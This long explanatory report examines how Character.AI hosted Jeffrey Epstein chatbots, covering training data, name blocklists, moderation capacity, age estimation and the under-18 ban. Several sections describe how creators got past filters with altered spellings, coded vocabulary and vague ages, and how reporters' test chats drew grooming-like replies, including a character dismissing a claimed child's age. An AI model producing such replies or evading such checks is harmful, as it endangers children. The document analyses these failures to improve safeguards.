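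Villains' dialogue in the training data seems to make a model less safe. For *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), researchers identified 21 villains among 95 roles and trained versions of a small Llama model on data containing different shares of the villains' dialogue, from none to half. With each increase, the model became better at playing characters and scored worse on safety. Character.AI's Kaiju models are larger than the ones in these experiments, and the company has not published what dialogue it trains on, so the size of the effect on its site is unknown.

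*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well leading models played characters ranging from moral paragons to pure villains, and found that the performances became less convincing as the characters became worse. The models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative traits, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. Those with the strongest safety training did particularly badly. This suggests that a creator's description is not enough by itself to produce a convincing manipulator. An Epstein character that flatters a user and asks for secrets probably needs both a willing creator and a fairly permissive model.

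The 46% failure rate on adult content and Character.AI's shortage of refusals make a strong case against the filters too. But a filter is only the last safeguard, and most filters would let through a sentence like the "social construct" reply. Training the model to respond safely to a stated age would address the problem earlier, and it would also work for characters that moderators don't know about. On this evidence, the creator supplied the Epstein manner, but the model's training and the lack of an effective rule about age probably had more influence on how the chatbot replied when a user claimed to be a child.

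A direct test would be fairly simple. Someone could give the same Epstein definition to an unmodified Llama model and to Character.AI's adapted version, with the filters on and off, and send each the same message a few hundred times. Outsiders can test the unmodified model, but only the company, or whoever takes over its systems, can test the adapted one this way. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

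### What a stricter system would cost

In the slides for their talk, Wei and colleagues illustrate the platforms' dilemma with Asuka, a sharp-tongued anime character, and a user who tells her that they feel suicidal. With strict safety training, the model drops the role and recites its guidelines. With a strict filter, the user sees only a notice that the platform has blocked the content. With neither, Asuka insults the user and urges them to kill themselves, which is true to the character and very dangerous.

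The slides present the first two outcomes as losses of authenticity and creative freedom. Both are also poor responses because they offer the user no help. The scripted refusal even responds to a confession of distress as if it were a request for forbidden instructions. After leaving the role, the model still needs to say something useful. If a user claims to be 14, it might say plainly that the chat is for adults and suggest someone they could talk to if an adult online has been asking them for secrets.

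Wei and colleagues would prefer platforms to label each character's risks and let users choose. That might suit adults, but the label could attract a child who is curious about Epstein.

The labels would come from a program that predicts which characters are unsafe without reading their replies. Another language model first uses each character's name, tags, description and opening scene to sort it by traits such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. The program combines these traits with the character's popularity and whether the site allows it to produce adult content. Its best version reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of flagged characters that were unsafe with the share of unsafe characters that the program flagged.

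The task was easier than a moderator's because the researchers left out characters that were only slightly less safe than average. The predictor was also much weaker on particular harms, with a best score of 0.71 for persuasion and manipulation and 0.59 for adult content. The company could probably improve on this, since it can read the full definitions that most creators hide from other users. Such a program would detect an Epstein character described as a vain, manipulative host with a private island, however its creator spelled the name. At its present accuracy, it would be better suited to prioritizing characters for human review than to removing them automatically.

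## How name filters and removals missed the Epstein characters

Character.AI's rules already forbade much of what the reporters found. The terms of service that Gazetteer SF quoted in October 2024 banned impersonation and any content that "constitutes sexual exploitation or abuse of a minor". The company's Community Guidelines include the line "Don't impersonate public figures or private individuals", according to *Impersonation Prohibition*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas also records that the guidelines ban grooming.

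ConductAtlas first captured the guidelines on 11 May 2026, two months after Futurism's article. They still described a special chat model for under-18s, although the company had barred under-18s from chatting the previous November. The company therefore probably wrote the guidelines before the ban, which would mean the same rules applied when Futurism ran its tests.

No clause in the archive specifically forbids glorifying a criminal. The closest one, which ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* reproduces, bans "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence", along with terrorism and extremist ideologies. A simulation of a school shooting would clearly violate it, but an Epstein character that invites the user to watch volleyball might not. To remove that character, a moderator would probably have to cite the ban on impersonation.

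The company did not enforce that ban evenly. The guidelines allow the use of a real person's name in "permissible contexts" without defining them, and characters based on celebrities were among the most popular on the site. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that in early 2025 accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds could no longer open characters based on people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish. An adult's account could still open all of them. The company apparently considered such characters acceptable for adults, although Bezos and Eilish are unlikely to have given permission. Because so many popular characters broke the rule, moderators had grounds to remove any of them but little help in deciding which. In practice, outside complaints often determined which ones they removed.

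### The checks on a new character

Character.AI has not published a full account of how it screens characters, but it has mentioned blocklists, other automated tools, user reports and human review in its statements and policies.

Character.AI first uses a blocklist to screen out unwanted characters. In March 2025, the company said it kept adding to the list to stop them "from being created by a user in the first place" (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*). Comparing a name with a list takes a computer almost no time, so the company can check every new character. It uses "industry-standard" lists as well as its own, and in October 2024 it announced that it would add recently removed characters to its own lists, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

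A classifier could check a character's description and greeting as well as its name, estimate how likely the character is to break the rules, and block it or send it to a moderator if the estimate is high enough. Character.AI's privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automated proprietary content blocking tools*, mentions tools meant to "block certain violating content before it can be posted". The policy does not specify whether these tools check character definitions.

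More is known about the checks on conversations. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Character.AI and three competitors to describe the safeguards they had in place between July and September 2025. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI reported using classifiers on the replies of all the models where the regulator would expect them. It also reported using classifiers and keyword blocklists on users' messages in adults' chats. The regulator did not test these answers. TBIJ published its conversation with "Bestie Epstein" three weeks after the period ended, so these classifiers may well have checked that character's replies and let them through.

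Once a character is published, the company relies partly on users to report what the automated checks missed. During those three months it confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm, or about 58 a day in total. Reporting probably works poorly for a character like Epstein, because most people who open a chat with it have searched for it, and those who would object are unlikely to search for his name.

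Human moderators are the last check on characters. Character.AI promises "both automated moderation and human review" in its Community Guidelines, according to ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*. In September 2025 the company had 37 people working on trust and safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of whom were contractors. If users created 300,000 characters a day and all 16 moderators worked every day, each would have to read 18,750 characters a day, or one every 1.5 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Moderators can therefore review only the small share of characters that a program or a person flags.

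### Matching a misspelled name

Whether a program catches RadarOnline's three altered names depends on how it compares spellings. Suppose the blocklist contains "Jeffrey Epstein" and the program ignores capital letters.

Exact matching finds only the specified sequence of characters. The program treats the digit 1 as no closer to the letter i than any other character is, and it treats Ê and E as different characters, so all three altered names get through.

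A more careful program normalises each name before comparing it, converting look-alike characters to plain letters. It strips the accent from "Êpstein" and turns the 1 in "Epste1n" into an i, so both names match. "Epsten" still gets through because it has no look-alike characters to convert.

Programs can catch such misspellings by counting edits, where one edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of a single character. Adding an i turns "Epsten" into "Epstein", so a program that allows one edit would flag the name. It would also catch the other two without normalising them, since each has one wrong character. Normalising is still useful because it converts disguised letters first, which leaves the permitted edit for a real misspelling.

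The table adds two other names from the coverage and one innocent one. In the last column, the blocklist contains only the surname.

| Character name | Exact match | Normalised | Normalised, one edit allowed | Surname only, normalised, one edit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Epstein | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Jeffrey Epste1n | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Jeffrey Epsten | missed | missed | caught | caught |
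| Dad Jeffrey Êpstein | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Bestie Epstein | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Brian Epstein | allowed | allowed | allowed | flagged by mistake |

A filter has to match the surname alone to catch "Bestie Epstein", but it then also catches Brian Epstein, the Beatles' manager, whom a fan of the band might well want to talk to. Allowing names to differ by one letter brings in more innocent people, including anyone called Eppstein or Ebstein. The problem is worse with short names. For example, "Diddy" is one letter away from "Daddy", which is probably much more common in the names of role-play characters.

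The company has not disclosed how it matched names, but two episodes suggest that the matching was fairly literal. In October 2024 Gazetteer SF could not find a character named "Adolf Hitler" but did find "Adolf_Hitler1488", whose number is a neo-Nazi code. A program that compared whole names would miss the second name, but one that looked for "hitler" anywhere in a name would catch it. A separate filter did block almost everything the character wrote.

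In the other episode, Character.AI removed characters from Harry Potter and other Warner Bros. properties in late 2024. Harrison Dupré found in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back* that "Sirius Black" had largely disappeared while "Sirius Orion Black" still worked. Most "Severus Snape" characters were gone, but "Dad Snape" and "Husband Snape" remained. Some users called Harry Potter "the boy who lived", which no comparison of spellings would catch. A classifier that read the description might catch it, as might a program that predicts unsafe characters from their traits.

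Futurism's reporters apparently found a character named "Jeffrey Epstein" in March 2026. Poor matching can't explain this, because even exact matching would have stopped the character if the name had been on the blocklist when a user created it. The company had removed Epstein characters in October 2024, when, by its own account, it added removed characters to its blocklists. Perhaps it never added Epstein's name, or perhaps the character was older than the entry and the company checked only new characters against the list. The altered spellings that RadarOnline reported are a hint that the plain name was blocked by early 2026, since people have little reason to misspell a name that the site accepts, but the users may only have expected a block.

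### What false alarms cost

A filter that almost always gets the answer right can still be wrong about most of the characters it flags. Suppose that users create 300,000 characters a day and that ten of them are forbidden. Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, apart from the rough scale of the first. Each day the filter would produce

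- 10 × 0.9 = 9 correct flags,
- 299,990 × 0.001 ≈ 300 false alarms, and
- 10 − 9 = 1 miss.

Only nine of the 309 flags would be correct. If the company deleted every flagged character automatically, it would wrongly delete about 300 a day. If the 16 moderators checked the flags instead, each would have about 19 a day to read, which is manageable. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 3,000 flags a day, still with only nine correct, and each moderator would have 188 to check on top of the reports from users.

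At one miss a day, 20 forbidden characters would be online after 20 days if nobody removed any. RadarOnline reported the same number, but the match is not evidence about the real filter, because different inputs would have given a different answer.

If the company eventually removes the characters its filter misses, the number online settles at the daily misses multiplied by the average number of days each stays up. With one miss a day and 20 days to removal, about 20 are online at any time. The company could cut that to two by raising the filter's catch rate from 90% to 99%, or by keeping the filter as it is and finding and removing missed characters within two days. Faster removal may well be easier, because searching for names that have caused trouble before doesn't require a better classifier.

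Character.AI probably has the real figures, or could work them out. When eSafety asked for the error rates of the company's tools, Character.AI said that its methods did not translate into such metrics and that it measured precision and recall, among other things. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules (about 3% in the example above), and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the tool flags (about 90%). Both measure error, and an outsider would need them to judge the filters, but the regulator's report does not give their values.

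False alarms seem a weak excuse for failing to screen for Epstein's name. They are a good reason not to delete every character named Epstein automatically, but the company could hold such characters until a moderator had reviewed them. A moderator could clear one based on Brian Epstein, the Beatles' manager, in a few seconds. The surname is uncommon enough that the queue would probably have been short, even in a month when Jeffrey Epstein dominated the news.

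### Creators who share ways around the rules

Some creators help each other evade filters. *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined harmful characters active on five platforms, including Character.AI, at the end of January 2025. It also drew on discussions on Reddit, 4chan and Discord, where users exchanged advice on building characters and getting past safeguards. Their methods included alternative spellings, coded vocabulary borrowed from anime fans and vagueness about a character's age. Alternative spellings were therefore a known tactic a year before the press reported the altered Epstein names.

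Graphika also found that some groups kept catalogues of characters outside the platforms that hosted them. Hiding a character from a platform's search results does not stop anyone who already has the link from opening it.

Much of the organised effort went into sexual role-play and eating disorders. Graphika traces some characters to an existing online community of true-crime fans devoted to serial killers and mass murderers, but attributes extremist characters without a sexual purpose to individuals acting on their own. Nobody has established where the Epstein characters came from. A creator can swap an i for a 1 without instruction, and names like "Bestie Epstein" and the jokes about his island look more like the work of individuals following a meme than of an organised group.

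The largest figure in Graphika's report, more than 10,000 chatbots presented as sexualised minors, is a poor guide to Character.AI. Almost all of them were on Chub AI, a site with far looser rules, and the other four platforms together had a little over 100. Graphika also found few hateful and violent extremist characters, with no more than 50 on any platform. Counts made by searching are minimums, and this one may be too low. Three months earlier, Gazetteer SF had found at least 36 characters on Character.AI based on just two school shooters, Adam Lanza and Salvador Ramos. Character.AI may have removed many of them in between, or Graphika's search terms may have missed some.

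### Removal after a complaint

Character.AI has removed characters on request since its early days. Fortune (2023) reported that Shazeer said in July 2023 that the company had a lawyer and responded to any takedown request. A spokesperson said the company had by then received only a few requests to remove characters' pictures and had granted them all.

In October 2024, Brian Crecente, who founded the games website Kotaku, posted about a chatbot imitating his murdered niece, Jennifer. Character.AI removed it soon afterwards, replying that it "has policies against impersonation". The company also suspended the user who had made the chatbot, Gazetteer SF noted, citing the news site Decrypt. The newspaper's own story, published the same day, led to the removal of characters imitating Epstein, Weinstein and Hitler's wife Eva Braun, along with simulations of the Sandy Hook shooting and of Combs's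 parties. The company announced the removals the following afternoon. Six party simulators had accumulated more than 600,000 chats before the company acted.

That month the BBC found chatbots of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Russell took her own life at 14 after viewing material about suicide online, and two other teenagers murdered Ghey in 2023, when she was 16. Nolan quotes the foundation set up in Russell's memory, which told the BBC that the chatbots were an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation".

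In March 2025, Megan Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting a chatbot of her late son, Sewell Setzer III. She had sued the company five months earlier over his suicide at 14, which followed an intense attachment to one of the site's chatbots. Her lawyers ran what they called a simple search and found several more chatbots with his name and picture, including one that displayed the message "help me". The company told Nolan that it had removed the characters and was adding to its blocklist. Its staff would have known Setzer's name well from the lawsuit, so their failure to keep it off the site makes the failure to block Epstein's less surprising.

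The same thing happened with the Epstein characters. The company removed some after press reports, and reporters later found more. After the company filed for bankruptcy, Harrison Dupré called its approach to safety "deeply reactive", and these events support her description.

### Similar characters that stayed up

In December 2024, two months after the removals that followed Gazetteer SF's article, Futurism reported that Character.AI hosted many characters based on school shooters and their victims. The company told Forbes that the "Characters have been removed from the platform". Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* that the company had removed only the exact characters Futurism had pointed out. Many others were still online more than a month later.

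In early 2025, a test account that Futurism had registered as a 14-year-old's received an email with the subject line "Vladislav Ribnikar sent you a message". Vladislav Ribnikar is a primary school in Belgrade where a 13-year-old boy shot dead nine pupils and a security guard in 2023. A button in the email led to a role-play set in a classroom there, where the user's classmates had the first names of the killer and eight of the girls he killed.

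The tester had briefly used this character during the earlier investigation, so the email was a reminder about an old chat, not a suggestion from the whole site. It was still a distinct failure, because a person normally has to look for a harmful character, but here the company's own software brought one to a user it had recorded as 14. The software evidently sent such reminders without checking whether the character was suitable for the recipient, even though the character had hundreds of thousands of chats and the school's full name as its title.

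After Futurism contacted the company, the character stopped working, but its creator's profile stayed online and displayed more characters based on the same shooting. In the Crecente case, by contrast, the company suspended the creator. After removing a character, a moderator can look through its creator's profile for others in about a minute, which is perhaps the easiest check available.

No report describes Character.AI emailing anyone about an Epstein character, but the shooter episode suggests how Epstein characters could have survived repeated complaints. If moderators treat a newspaper's list as the whole problem, they will delete the characters on it and leave the rest. Demir's promise to Metro covered removing "the characters you shared", rather than all Epstein characters.

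### The scale of the site and the search box

In its defence, Character.AI has pointed to the scale of its site and to work that outsiders can't see. The company had told Nolan that users create "hundreds of thousands" of new characters a day eleven months before Demir gave the same figure in almost the same words, so it is better read as a standing description than as a measurement from February 2026. The company says it also removes some characters before anyone complains. Nobody outside the company sees the characters that the blocklist stops, so news reports cover only the failures, and readers can't tell from them what share of Epstein characters the blocklist catches.

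Character.AI also did more than some of its competitors. Chub AI and Nomi told eSafety that they had no staff dedicated to trust and safety, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5. The regulator still judged Character.AI's team small for its number of users. Harrison Dupré reported that the company had begun recruiting for the team while facing two lawsuits over harm to minors.

Critics reply that nobody had to read hundreds of thousands of definitions to find these characters. TBIJ called "Bestie Epstein" easy to find, Barrientos said the same of the March 2026 characters, and Garcia's lawyers needed only a simple search. Anyone at the company could have run the same searches. Checking 200 notorious names for a minute each would take one employee three hours and 20 minutes a day. The company can't find every bad character on a site that large, but the site's size doesn't explain why Epstein's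 name kept turning up after the company had removed characters with that name.

The Warner Bros. removals make the company's position harder to defend because they show that Character.AI could remove characters by name across several franchises at once, including some with millions of chats, when it had a reason to. The removals were patchy, but they went well beyond deleting a list of links from a reporter. The company cited copyright law and would not tell Harrison Dupré whether Warner Bros. had asked for them. Part of its emailed statement, about having "recently removed a group of Characters", repeated its October 2024 announcement word for word.

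Choosing which names to block is harder than searching for them. In October 2024 the site apparently blocked Hitler and Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014, yet it had at least 16 versions of Lanza and 20 of Ramos. Someone has to decide whether to block every convicted murderer, or a dictator whom pupils might question for a history lesson. Epstein is a clear case, because the company had already taken down characters based on him.

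A platform can also hide a character without deleting it. Chai told eSafety that when its classifiers flagged a character as unsuitable for children, it removed the character from its public feed and default search. Character.AI could have done the same with any character whose name resembled Epstein's while a moderator reviewed it. People with a direct link could still have opened the character, but it would no longer have appeared in searches for the name.

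The name of every Epstein character or scene mentioned in the coverage contained his surname or a spelling that differed from it by one letter. This is partly because reporters searched for his name, which would have missed a character that described him without naming him.

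## How the age limit worked and what it left open

From 25 November 2025, Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s was supposed to keep children away from any Epstein character that the filters had missed. The ban could work only if the company knew which users were under 18. The company had a declared age for every account. Users enter this age when they sign up, and a later message such as "I'm 14" does not change it.

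### From a date of birth to a ban

Until late 2025, the company asked new users for their date of birth but not for proof. App stores added little protection. A parent whose teenage son downloaded the app in 2023 told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Apple's store rated it 12+ at the time, below the company's own minimum. In mid-2025, according to eSafety, Apple's store still checked ages only if someone had turned on parental controls.

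The separate model the company introduced for under-18s in December 2024 also depended on the declared age. The company told eSafety that this version had a narrower set of characters and stricter filters. Teenagers received a notice after an hour on the service. From March 2025, parents could see how long their child spent with each character, but only if the child invited them.

Testers posing as children still received alarming replies. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published a selection that September under the heading "Age is Just a Number". One came from a character playing a 34-year-old teacher, who had confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old. The service did not accept 12-year-olds, so that account presumably had a higher declared age. That age would determine whether the reply came from the adult model or the under-18 model.

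In early 2025, the company blocked teenagers' accounts from using characters of real people. This should have kept them from the Epstein characters months before the ban, but nobody appears to have tested whether it did. Harrison Dupré tried characters of very famous people, and if the company worked from a list of names, "Jeffrey Epste1n" might have escaped it. As she pointed out, any child could avoid the block by claiming to be over 18, and the company had not promised to verify anyone's age.

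eSafety asked Character.AI and three competitors which age checks they had in place on 30 September 2025, and concluded that none had a robust way of estimating or checking a user's age beyond asking for it. Children could therefore still reach the parts of these services intended for adults. The regulator had earlier called relying only on a self-declared age "both flawed and inadequate". Character.AI said that it permanently banned or suspended users it found were below its minimum age. Without a systematic check, it presumably found them through reports or because they revealed their age.

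eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026, and 5% of them had used Character.AI at some point. Australia has about 2.5 million children of that age, so the figure corresponds to roughly 125,000. The survey included children of 10, 11 and 12, who were too young to have an account at all.

On 29 October 2025, the company announced the ban and limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, a limit that would fall as the deadline approached. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company acted at least partly in response to questions from regulators. According to MLex's summary of the announcement (MLex, 2025), the company would also fund a new non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on the safety of AI entertainment.

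Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. But Megan Garcia, who was suing the company and whose son had died, called the plan for verifying ages "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". Her objection was reasonable at the time, because the announcement gave a date for the ban but few details of how the company would identify minors.

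### How the company estimated ages

More details emerged over the following days, mainly from the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and from company staff on Reddit. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), software first predicted whether an account holder was under 18, using login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies, including linked social media accounts. Anand told the New York Times that an in-house tool also analysed users' chats, Futurism reports. The system also considered the kind of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company has not published how much weight each signal carried.

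If the software predicted that a user was under 18, the company immediately moved the account to the restricted version. An adult who objected could send a selfie to Persona, an outside firm that estimates age from a face. If the selfie was inconclusive, Persona asked for a government ID.

The company therefore asked for proof only after its software had flagged an account. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would never see the request or have reason to know that the check existed. This design is common. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT predicts age from signals such as general topics of conversation and the times of day when someone uses the account. The prediction can override a declared date of birth, and ChatGPT too relies on Persona. Persona advises clients to begin with the easiest check and ask for documents only when necessary, and its *Verifying Age*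 warns that "no single technology provides perfect accuracy".

Anand said the system would begin in the United States and reach other countries over the next few months. On 17 November PiunikaWeb reported complaints from adults who had been warned that they would lose their chats but could not yet find the option to verify their age. PiunikaWeb also reported that on the day of the deadline, users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand were writing that nothing had changed for them, and that some American adults had never seen an age check.

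Australia's regulator, eSafety, has published two different dates for the end of under-18 chat in the country. Its guide to the service gives 25 November 2025, the date in the company's announcement. Its later findings, finalised after it consulted the company again, put both the start of age assurance and the end of under-18 chat in early 2026. The later account is probably right, since it describes what the company had done rather than what it planned. If so, even Australian teenagers who had given their real age could keep chatting for weeks after the ban was due.

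No published account says when the age limit took effect in Britain, where Metro had reported about 20 Epstein characters by 9 February 2026. If the British rollout was as slow as the Australian one, some teenagers there could still have talked to those characters in early 2026 without lying about their age.

### Minors with adult accounts

Once the system was running, a minor could still reach an Epstein character from an account registered as an adult's. The age-prediction software was meant to stop this, but it might miss some minors.

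Suppose that a service has 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to minors. The software detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are invented, because Character.AI has not published its own. They would leave

- 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 minors still chatting, and
- 9,000 × 0.05 = 450 adults who have to prove their age.

In total the software would flag 1,350 accounts, and a third of them would belong to adults.

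The assumed share of minors is close to the share in the company's records, but those records probably understate the true figure. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a notice that a coalition of state attorneys general filed in the company's bankruptcy case in October 2026. Citing a complaint by Kentucky, the states say that users had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18. That is just under one in ten, not counting minors who claimed to be adults. The states think the company probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adults'. The figure of "at least 2.1 million" minors in coverage of the bankruptcy sale may well come from the same count of declared ages.

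A detection rate of 90% can also overstate how well the software works. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 minors gave their real date of birth. The company can identify them without the software, which has therefore found only 200 of the 300 who posed as adults, or two-thirds. After a ban, teenagers who give their real date of birth lose access to the chats, so new users have more reason to lie. If all 1,000 minors lied and the software still found two-thirds of them, about 333 would go undetected instead of 100.

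The company can catch more of them by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it then flags more adults too. The rates in this table are again invented:

| How readily the software flags accounts | Minors detected | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors still chatting | Adults asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 70% | 1% | 300 | 90 |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 100 | 450 |
| Readily | 98% | 15% | 20 | 1,350 |

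Moving from the first row to the second adds fewer than two checks on adults for each additional minor detected, while moving from the second to the third adds more than eleven. Real systems tend to behave this way because the last minors to be found are those who look most like adults in the data. A 17-year-old who logs in late at night and writes long, careful messages is hard to tell from a 19-year-old who does the same.

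A minor whom the service fails to identify as underage gets the adult model and can open any character that an adult can. With millions of users, the service would have had many such minors at any plausible error rate, and they could have talked to an Epstein character.

### The privacy objection

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban but complained to Nolan that the company had not explained how it would keep its methods "privacy-preserving". Many adults would share her concern. In the example, 450 people who had done nothing wrong could keep using the site only if they sent a picture of their face to a firm they may never have heard of. Some of them had written about very private things on the site.

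The main reply is that few of these adults would need to do more than take a selfie. If the selfie settled nine cases in ten, 45 adults would have to show an identity document, or one in 200 adults on the service. Character.AI said that it would never have access to these documents and that Persona would delete them after a week. A company can also avoid collecting the selfie. The chat service Discord says in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* that its face scan runs on the user's own device and that Discord receives only an age group. The obvious alternative, asking everyone for a document, would affect all 9,000 adults.

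Asking for proof seems justified on these figures. It removes 900 minors from the adult service, and most of the adults it inconveniences lose a minute or two. Adults who lack a suitable document, or whose ages the software estimates poorly from their faces, are inconvenienced more and should have another way to appeal.

The reply is weaker on the age prediction that comes first, because it uses data about all 10,000 users, including their chats. The promise to delete identity documents after a week does not limit how long Character.AI could keep its own estimates. Harrison Dupré reported that the user data it later offered for sale included "risk scores", and it is not clear whether those include age estimates. For most users this is the larger loss of privacy, and deleting identity documents sooner would not reduce it. Requiring the company to delete the signals it used once it has made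 its estimate would help more.

### A child's age in an adult's chat

The press investigations mostly tested how the characters replied to a user who claimed to be a child, not whether the age prediction worked. An adult reporter, apparently using an adult's account, told an Epstein character that she was a child, and the character continued the conversation. Even perfect age prediction would not have restricted her account, because she was an adult.

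A safeguard that reads the conversation should have acted here. The model or a separate classifier should first have stopped the character from replying as it did. The company could then have treated the stated age as evidence that the account belonged to a minor and asked for proof of age. Its in-house tool analysed chats, so it could in principle have detected a message such as "I'm 14", which is much stronger evidence of age than a taste for cartoon characters. The company has not said whether the tool looked for such statements or how quickly it acted on them.

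A character answers within seconds, so if the software reviews accounts once a day, a child can have an entire conversation with an Epstein character before losing access. The published tests end with the character's replies, so they don't show whether the company later flagged any of the testers' accounts.

Character.AI said that it banned or suspended users it found to be too young, but in Metro's exchange a user who claimed to be nine could continue by typing a new age. Either the company did not treat a stated age as a finding that a user was underage, or it was not checking for underage users at that moment.

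Verifying a user's age cannot replace checking the conversation. Suppose an adult proves their age to Persona and then tells an Epstein character that they are 14. They may be writing fiction, testing the site or looking for sexual material about children. The company knows that no child is present, but a reply in which the character flirts with a 14-year-old is still the kind of content its rules forbid for all users. The right response is therefore much the same whatever the account's declared age.

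### What teenagers' accounts could still open

Teenagers who had given their real age could also come across Epstein content on the site. After the ban, they could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. Barrientos reported that in March 2026 they could also generate images and read scene descriptions, including the one for "Epstein Island Adventure".

The company already had the right age, so no age check would have helped. It needed to hide scenes about Epstein from accounts it knew belonged to minors, and to filter the images those accounts could make. EMARKETER writes that image-making for minors would have "safety limits". The pictures of restrained figures in the reported screenshots suggest that those limits either did not cover such scenes or were too loose.

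Character.AI could have blocked teenagers' accounts from opening the scene "Epstein Island Adventure", whose cast consisted of real people. A year earlier, it had stopped those accounts from opening characters based on real people, but it seems not to have applied the restriction to scenes. Of the ways a minor could encounter an Epstein character on the site, this one is the hardest to excuse, because the company did not have to guess anyone's age or interpret a conversation to prevent it.

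It was probably also the least dangerous. A scene description lacks much of what makes a chatbot resemble a groomer, such as answering back, asking for secrets and adapting to a child's replies. But a description can make a child curious about the character, and the child then needs only a new account with a false date of birth to start talking to the character.

The attorneys general make a related complaint about Stories, a feature the ban on open-ended chat did not cover. It is unclear whether the Epstein scenes belonged to Stories or to a separate part of the site.

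### How well the ban worked

Evidence of how well the age limit worked is indirect, because Character.AI has not published how many accounts it moved to the restricted version, how many users passed the selfie check or how many minors it later found among its adult accounts.

Some evidence suggests that the ban had an effect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that Reddit filled with teenagers asking for alternatives after the announcement. They would have had little reason to ask if they could all have stayed by changing a date of birth. Complaints from wrongly flagged adults also show that the software was flagging users, though not how accurately. Anand said that the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of previous safety measures, so part of the decline in teenage users came before the ban.

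The Illinois Attorney General's statement on the states' notice, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), calls the limits on minors incomplete and open to circumvention, and warns that a future owner could reverse them. The states had been negotiating with the company and had reasons to press their case, and no court had ruled on it. Still, a ban based on estimated age clearly applies only to the minors whom the company identifies, and a company can drop a policy it adopted voluntarily. The states want any buyer to use age assurance that does not rely only on self-declared birthdates.

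Jain raised a different concern, that an age limit does not change the chatbots' design. The Epstein characters partly support her point. Four months after the announcement, one on the adult service still responded to a user who claimed to be underage with an argument about social constructs. The ban reduced the number of children who could receive that reply but did not stop the chatbot from giving it.

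### Where some of the teenagers went

Smaller services were recruiting teenagers who had lost their chats. Effie Webb, who had talked to "Bestie Epstein" the previous year, reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers for the Bureau's June 2026 article. Many of the platforms required no verifiable proof of age, and users often only had to tick a box. Their characters included an uncle who promised to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way".

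Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He put the age of his core users at 16 to 25, "give or take". Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it. His site described users' conversations as encrypted and private, but he could read all of them, so a teenager who left Character.AI to avoid sending a selfie could end up with less privacy on Seewa.

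Seewa AI had nearly 400 users when Webb spoke to Campo, far fewer than Character.AI. OpenCharacter's developer, Minh Luong, said it had 100,000 users and that the first came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. The article does not give OpenCharacter's launch date, so some of them may have moved before the ban. Luong said that most of its chats were romantic or sexual and that its users were "on the younger side", but the platform collected no data on age.

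None of this shows how many teenagers moved to other sites. The developers were describing their own customers, partly from impressions, and nobody has published a survey of the users Character.AI shut out. Some may have given up companion chatbots altogether, and for them the ban probably did what the company intended. Those who moved to a site with a tick-box age check may have had less protection there than with Character.AI's under-18 model.

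Stricter checks could push more of them in that direction. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app called AICHIKI with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would drive users away. He has a commercial interest in believing this, but that same interest gives every small operator a reason not to be the first to check. His app had raised its minimum age from 13 to 16, again relying on users to state their own age.

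The Bureau does not report any Epstein characters on these services. But OpenCharacter let users connect their own language models, including some with the safety training removed, which Luong said would "pretty much say anything". A teenager who wrote an Epstein character there would not have needed to misspell his name, as they would have on Character.AI to get past its blocklist.

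## Harm to children and survivors, and the defence of such characters as fiction

A teenager who reached an Epstein character, on Character.AI or elsewhere, could have received replies that closely resemble what abusers write to children. The effect of such replies on a child is much harder to establish. Some survivors' advocates object to the characters even if no child ever opens one, and their objection has to be weighed against the freedom to write fiction about terrible people.

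### Grooming and the dismissal of an age gap

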